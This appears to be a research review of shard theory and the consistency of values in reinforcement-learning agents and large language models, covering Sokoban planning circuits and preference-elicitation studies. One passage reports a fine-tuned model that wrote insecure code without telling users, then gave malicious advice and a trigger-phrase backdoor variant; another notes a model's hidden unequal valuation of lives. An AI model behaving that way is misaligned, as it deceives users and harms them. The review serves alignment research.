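In the 2024 study, the researchers also concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in the strict sense of comparing several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign that the network held two plans at once or gave either a value.

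A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues partly worked out the algorithm from the weights (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store its intended paths. High activation at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means a box there will later move right. When they erased the information these channels carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

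The plan develops in several stages:

1. The network marks a few likely moves next to each box and target.
2. Small filters extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same filters pass these back along a path that leads nowhere, which removes the path and lets an alternative develop.
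4. If two paths start from the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

In one level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the connections through which the paths suppress each other, and both plans stayed active. So the network can hold competing plans, but it doesn't choose between them using an accurate estimate of reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward with each step, yet the path channels don't encode a path's length. A short path usually wins only because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

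They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Whether the label fits depends on how strictly we define it. The agent builds plans, rejects impossible ones and acts on the result, but it chooses by a rough rule and never adds up the consequences of each plan. They found the same main features in four other networks they trained independently.

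These results help answer Lang's question about how plain reinforcement could produce a planner. Each filter stores a small fact about the game, such as where a box ends up if it moves right. Using that fact requires no search, and training could strengthen the filter like any other useful habit. The network performs a simple search by applying such filters repeatedly. Millidge's distinction between stored answers and fresh searches therefore describes two levels of the same system. His doubts about search in a single pass through a network with no loops may still be right, since this agent has loops and a memory, but Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence.

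The way paths suppress each other also offers a concrete model of bidding, in which the strongest bid wins rather than all bids being summed. But the rival paths are different ways of getting the same box onto a target. Nothing in the studies suggests that the agent has several values, or that it plans for different things in different contexts. One could test for this by training a Sokoban agent on levels where two kinds of target always appear side by side, then separating the targets. If the same path channels served both goals, the network would have a shared planner that several shards could influence, as Pope and Turner suppose.

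### From small agents to large ones

Planning also appears in game-playing networks with other designs. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found that the network in Leela, a strong chess program, had learned to look ahead. The evidence in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) is more indirect. Its model draws its next chess move as an image and is never trained to predict anything further ahead. But a simple probe can read the squares of the opponent's reply and the model's own following move from its activations, most clearly about halfway through the network. The probe shows that this information is available, but we would need an intervention to know whether the model uses it to choose its move.

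*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes some evidence of limited planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. In some cases, the model represents where a line of text should end and uses this to choose the earlier words in that line. How far ahead such models plan, and how often, is still an open question.

The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million weights and the maze network 3.5 million, whereas Llama 3.1 405B has more than 100,000 times as many as either. Reinforcement alone taught the Sokoban network to plan and gave the maze network context-dependent goals, so we can't rule out either in a larger system on the grounds that reward could never produce it. The two networks provide much less evidence about how common planning and context-dependent goals are, or whether they occur together. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic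 agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The maze network also had no pretraining, unlike a language model.

The methods don't transfer easily to large language models either. In a maze or on a Sokoban board, an activation often corresponds to a place, so researchers can see what it tracks and move the activation, but a value such as honesty has no location. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that detailed explanations of large language models usually hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an explanation based on weights covers every input. To identify a shard in such a model, researchers would have to show that the same circuit promotes the same behaviour in many contexts and stays inactive in others.

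## How consistent are the values of large language models?

Researchers mostly study the values of large language models by offering the models choices, because nobody can yet trace a value such as honesty through a model's weights. If a model's choices on many subjects fit a single ranking, the model at least behaves like an agent with a utility function. Choices that don't fit one could result from shards, noise or the way the researchers asked the questions.

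### From choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world. They showed a model two at a time and asked which it would prefer. One pair, for example, was saving a child from a terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times, then swapped the two options and asked again.

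They then fit a utility function to the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ, but its utility varies around that average from one choice to the next, with variance σ². This allows for a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. Suppose x has an average utility of 1.5 and y of 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A program finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. If they also predict choices that played no part in the fitting, the model's preferences come close to a single ranking.

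Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 chat models, none newer than 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The more capable models, as measured by the general knowledge test MMLU, were more decisive, and a utility function fitted their choices better. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes would form a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Random answers would give 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles.

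In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as textbook theory says it should be. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the answer from the largest models was the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' activations using simple probes, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

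The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of consistent values than it seems, because the outcomes range from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child's life, and a model can avoid most cycles with only a rough sense of what matters. Larger models may also fit a utility function better partly because they understand the descriptions of the outcomes better.

### How the questions shape the answer

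Models sometimes pick the same letter whichever option it stands for. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". If a model always answers "A" and we ask it to choose between X and Y, then Y and Z, then Z and X, it picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is a cycle. If we ask each question in both orders and average the answers, every option wins half the time, and the same model looks perfectly consistent and indifferent between the options.

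Mazeika and colleagues think indifference is the right interpretation, because averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. The improvement supports averaging, but averaging would also hide a simple bias towards one letter, and a user who asks once gets a single answer rather than the average.

Forced choice can hide a model's tendency to refuse, because the model has to pick something. It can also hide a gap in the model's preferences, which would look just like indifference unless the experimenter offered slightly improved options.

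The exact wording seems to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and placed them within long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But the model still chose between two options in every version, so these results don't show whether a different kind of question would reveal the same values.

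In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested consistency using prices. They described a person's preferences to a model, then asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

A language model can rank options sensibly without having a stable measure of how much better one is than another. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $300 for a morning flight and $420 for an evening one. If both cost $250, the evening flight is the better offer by $120. But if the model, when asked to compare them directly, says that raising the evening fare by $60 would make the traveller indifferent, no set of dollar values fits all its answers. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements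 of this kind in all six models they tested, and repeating the questions doesn't remove them. The questions were about a described person's preferences, not the model's own.

### What happens when an option improves

The most direct challenge to *Utility Engineering* is *Incoherent Values?*, in which Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested how models' preferences change as an option improves step by step. They took some of the outcomes used in *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, forming a ladder from least to most desirable. A ladder about a new medicine, for instance, might run from slightly relieving a disease to curing it. They kept the 100 ladders that passed their checks and compared every step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects. If improving the medicine makes a model prefer a fixed statement less often, improving the medicine further shouldn't make the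 model prefer that statement more often.

Each model produced 3,000 curves, one for each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement. A curve passed if the ladder's share of wins never fell from one step to the next. On average across 16 models and settings, only 59.5 per cent of curves passed.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
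| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, so they could tell which version was better. But they didn't apply that ordering reliably when they compared each step with something else.

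Larger models were not clearly more consistent. GPT-5.4 mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0 per cent of the time. Letting a model reason first helped in five of the six cases. It helped least on the subjects where models were least consistent, such as religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements about these subjects in their training text.

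The test is strict because one small dip anywhere fails a whole curve. If dips were independent, an 8 per cent or so chance of a dip at each of the six steps would lower the pass rate to 59.5 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a step's position on the ladder predicted the choices they had held back well. So a utility function can still usefully summarise what these models choose, as Mazeika and colleagues found, even though it gets many comparisons wrong.

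In another respect the test is too lenient. A model that rejected every version of the medicine would pass, because its curve would be flat. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and with reasoning on, it had the smallest share of curves with a clear trend, 58.0 per cent. Its high score may therefore be partly due to cases where the improvements didn't affect its choices.

### One ranking or several?

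In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that cycles in a model's preferences come from several consistent rankings. They asked seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They also asked factual questions about the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

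Choices that come from a single ranking with independent noise must obey a rule. For example, a model that picks X over Y 60 per cent of the time and Y over Z 70 per cent of the time should pick X over Z at least 70 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, broke this rule badly. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Nearly every combination of model and subject broke the rule more than noise could explain. Keeping the wording of the prompt and the order of the options the same did not remove the violations.

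Three consistent rankings are enough to produce such a cycle. Suppose a model draws one of these at random each time it answers:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Voting theorists have long known that a group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members do.

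Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five rankings to each set of choices. This generally predicted held-back choices at least as well as fitting a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for the moral dilemmas, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. But Gemma 4 31B needed 3.1 for the jokes, so a model can have a single ranking on one subject and several on another.

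These rankings may not be shards, for several reasons. The fitted model draws its rankings at random, whereas the context determines which shards are active. Chawla and colleagues haven't checked the rankings against anything inside the networks. Multiple rankings also appeared on factual questions, where they can't represent values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking of US cities by size has Denver 41st, but two of its other rankings have it third. Some models also broke the rule on subjects where the method found only one ranking, so a mixture of rankings can't fully explain the violations.

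Another explanation would be closer to shard theory. The two people in a dilemma are part of the context, so a choice between an executive and an athlete might bring up different considerations from a choice between an athlete and an old woman. Chawla and colleagues mention comparisons on several dimensions as a possible cause of cycles, but they didn't test it. One could test it by naming all three people in every prompt and varying only which two the car might hit.

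### Random error and conflicting values

A model can also be inconsistent because it gives different answers to the same prompt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the mistakes of capable models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

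Suppose a model writes a program that has to pass one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model passes 80 per cent of the time, its average score is 0.8, so its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and its total error is the sum of the two, 0.20.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
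| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

With a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. A better model can therefore score as more incoherent simply because its few remaining mistakes are irregular. (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version based on probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.)

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These are usually the harder questions, where success rates are lower, so the arithmetic in the table doesn't explain the result. When the researchers split a model's answers to the same question by length of reasoning,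 the longer ones were also much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were as incoherent or more so, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

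These results do not necessarily contradict the finding of Ajayi and colleagues that reasoning makes preferences more consistent, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compared answers that happened to involve different amounts of reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4.

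Error-incoherence also differs from a conflict between values. Suppose a model always tells patients the truth about their illness and always flatters customers about their taste. It would answer the same question the same way every time, so its variance would be zero, yet its values would depend on the context. The dieter who eats the Oreo whenever the packet is on the table is just as predictable.

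| Hypothetical model | Same prompt repeated | Context changed | Many answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of values, plus noise | Answers vary | Average answer fits the same ranking | Noise cancels out |
| Stable values tied to contexts | Same answer | Ranking changes | Conflict remains |
| Several rankings drawn at random | Answers vary | Same mixture of rankings | Cycles can remain |

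Averaging reduced variance in the experiments, as statistical theory predicts. If we average four attempts by the model that passes 80 per cent of the time, its variance falls from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence from 80 to 50 per cent. Averaging would not reduce the error of the model that flatters customers.

*The Hot Mess of AI* is evidence against the view that capable models reliably pursue one goal over long tasks, but it isn't evidence for shards. Hägele and colleagues add that most of their tasks had clear right answers. If developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become most of the models' error as they improve and their other errors shrink.

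### Do stated preferences guide actions?

People usually work harder for something they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this is also true of seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with outcomes such as saving lives in particular countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, so the models were very consistent by that measure.

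Then the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. Half the time it was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and otherwise it was one the model had ranked low. A panel of other models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

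| Comparison | Share of wins | Combinations of model and task with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high or low | 51.2% for high | 0 of 28 |
| With or without a plea for effort | 76.8% for the plea | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% for "world-class" | 10 of 28 |

The models could evidently do better work when something in the prompt encouraged it, but the promise of an outcome they preferred did not improve their work. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, which training had probably taught them to avoid, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. The promised outcome could therefore affect the writing, so simple disbelief in the sponsor doesn't seem to explain why preferred outcomes brought no improvement.

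Models' preferences do seem to carry over to some kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice and refusing are more like choosing between options than writing a better essay is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to check consistency, by estimating a model's preferences once from economic choice tasks and once from its play in strategic games, then comparing the two.

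### When values conflict

The runaway-car dilemmas force a choice between values. Gemma 4 31B consistently protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model from the same family, had two main rankings, and neither fitted a simple principle. Under one, it spared a pregnant woman but sacrificed a child in a pushchair. Overall, the two models' rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.06). People's answers were also split in the same analysis, with a ranking much like Gemma 4's accounting for 59 per cent of comparisons and one that favoured doctors, executives and other high-status people accounting for 26 per cent.

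A model's choices can also conflict with the principles it states. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between outcomes that saved different numbers of lives in different countries. Its choices implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, but when asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) uses a method that could show whether a model's ranking of values is stable or depends on the options available. The model chooses between actions that each express one of six moral values, presented in all 15 pairs, all 20 groups of three, and all six together. If the model has a single ranking, a value that wins all its pairs should also win every larger group that includes it. If an option's presence activates other considerations, adding that option might change which value wins, even if the added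 option doesn't win.

Context also affects how models choose between the same options. According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version of a product after a cue related to pleasure as after a practical one. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, an increase of 248 per cent. An ordinary utility function can explain that, because a treat serves a different purpose from a routine purchase. The smallest effect, a 36 per cent increase when the money came from a gift card instead of a current account, is harder to explain this way.

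### When narrow training has broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones, which would be surprising if its values were separate habits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When asked about matters unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's.

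The effect depended on what the code implied about its author. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write equally insecure code but did not become generally malicious. Inoculation prompting, which gives an innocent reason for misbehaviour during training, relies on the same distinction. In another version, the model wrote insecure code and misbehaved more widely only when a trigger phrase appeared.

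This is strong evidence that something connects a model's behaviour in very different contexts. That connection need not be a bad thing. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make the choices that a simulated assembly of American citizens would make. They report that the fine-tuning reduced the model's political bias and that its effects carried over to new situations.

In the example of the baby, reinforcement spread to new contexts in proportion to the features they shared with the original one. In a language model, the features that matter are the ones the network uses to represent situations. A programming task and a question about the future of humanity have few words in common, so habits tied to surface features shouldn't spread from one to the other. But if the network represents both partly in terms of whether to harm someone, training on the first would affect the second.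 Shard theory can therefore accommodate the result, though it would not have predicted how far the effect spreads unless we already knew the network's features.

### Shards, a character or a utility function?

According to the persona explanation, a model learns from text to imitate many kinds of character, and later training and the conversation lead it to act as one of them. Ajayi and colleagues cite findings of stable representations of such characters inside models, connected with many aspects of the models' behaviour. On this view, training a model on insecure code affects its behaviour so widely because someone who secretly sabotages software would probably also give malicious advice.

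A short instruction can make a model answer as a different character, with different preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician, its preferences depended heavily on which one. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), two small Qwen3 models became more impatient when told to answer as a heroin user. In the smaller one, the hyperbolic discount rate *k* rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041, which lowers the value today of $100 in 100 days from $80 to $71. The ratio between the two rates was similar to the ratio between heroin users' and other people's, though both models were far more patient than either group.

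The explanations overlap, but they lead us to expect different things:

| Test | Contextual shards | Adopted character | One utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's assigned identity changes | Values change if the new prompt resembles different training situations | Many values change together, to fit the new character | The model's own ranking stays the same |
| Training changes one narrow habit | The change spreads to situations with similar features | It spreads to whatever else that sort of character would do | It affects every choice in which the changed value matters |
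| Good work leads to an outcome the model prefers | The work improves if training linked such outcomes with effort | The work improves if the character would try harder | The work improves if effort has little cost |
| The model becomes more capable | Consistency depends on what training rewards | The model imitates the character better, including any inconsistency | Choices fit one ranking more closely |

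The results on incentives are hardest to explain if a utility function governs everything a model does. They are easier to explain if the model is acting as a character. A professional writer, for example, may prefer one cause to another and still write equally well for both, but do worse work for a client who plans to hurt people. Shard theory can also explain the results, since training rewards good essays regardless of who benefits and discourages help with anything harmful.

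Finding that a utility function fits a model's preferences doesn't rule out the persona explanation either, because an imitated politician also has fairly stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues may have measured the preference ranking of the assistant that a model normally portrays. Ford and colleagues found that models are inconsistent about what a described person would pay, so we would expect a portrayed character to have roughly stable values with many errors in the details. The ladders showed roughly the same pattern.

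However, a persona can be as flexible an explanation as a shard. If a model behaves differently in two contexts, one can always say it was playing two characters. To test the explanation, researchers need to predict from human texts which traits go together, then train a model on one trait and check whether it also develops the others.

### What pretraining changes

Under Pope and Turner's definition, a shard must come from past reinforcement. Reinforcement seems unlikely to explain the imitation of politicians, because trainers presumably never rewarded Llama for sharing Trump's preferences. The model could have learned them by predicting text about him. Mazeika and colleagues also found that different models' utilities became more alike as the models grew, and suggest that this is because they learned from much of the same text.

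Ajayi and colleagues tested one model that had only been pretrained, the base version of GLM-4.5. Its preference for the ladder statement rose clearly with the statement's quality in 87.4 per cent of curves, compared with an average of 77.2 per cent across all the models and settings. So the model already tended to favour better outcomes before any reinforcement. Only 10.1 per cent of its curves passed the strict test. But the researchers scored it from the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of counting its choices, so its figures aren't comparable with those of the other models. The low pass rate therefore doesn't show that later training made the model more consistent.

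Pope replied to doubts about pretraining that the brain also learns mostly by prediction, while reward directs the result. This reply works well if prediction supplies concepts and skills, and reinforcement supplies the values. But a base model that can continue the writing of a kind person or a cruel one has learned patterns of valuing as well as facts. Reinforcement may then mostly make one of these patterns more likely, rather than build values.

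A shard theorist could widen the definition of a shard to include computations strengthened by learning to predict text. Much of the theory would still apply, because training on text, like reinforcement learning, changes the weights according to what worked in a particular context. But the claim that values come from reward would no longer hold in general, and a model's reward history would not be enough to predict its values.

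An experiment could measure how much each contributes. Trainers could reward a base model for admitting mistakes, but only when it acts as a particular mathematics tutor. They would then test the same tutor in an unrelated setting, such as a dispute with a neighbour, and a different character in a mathematics lesson. If the tutor also admitted mistakes in the dispute, that would favour the persona explanation. If the model admitted mistakes mainly in mathematics lessons, whichever character was teaching, that would favour shards.
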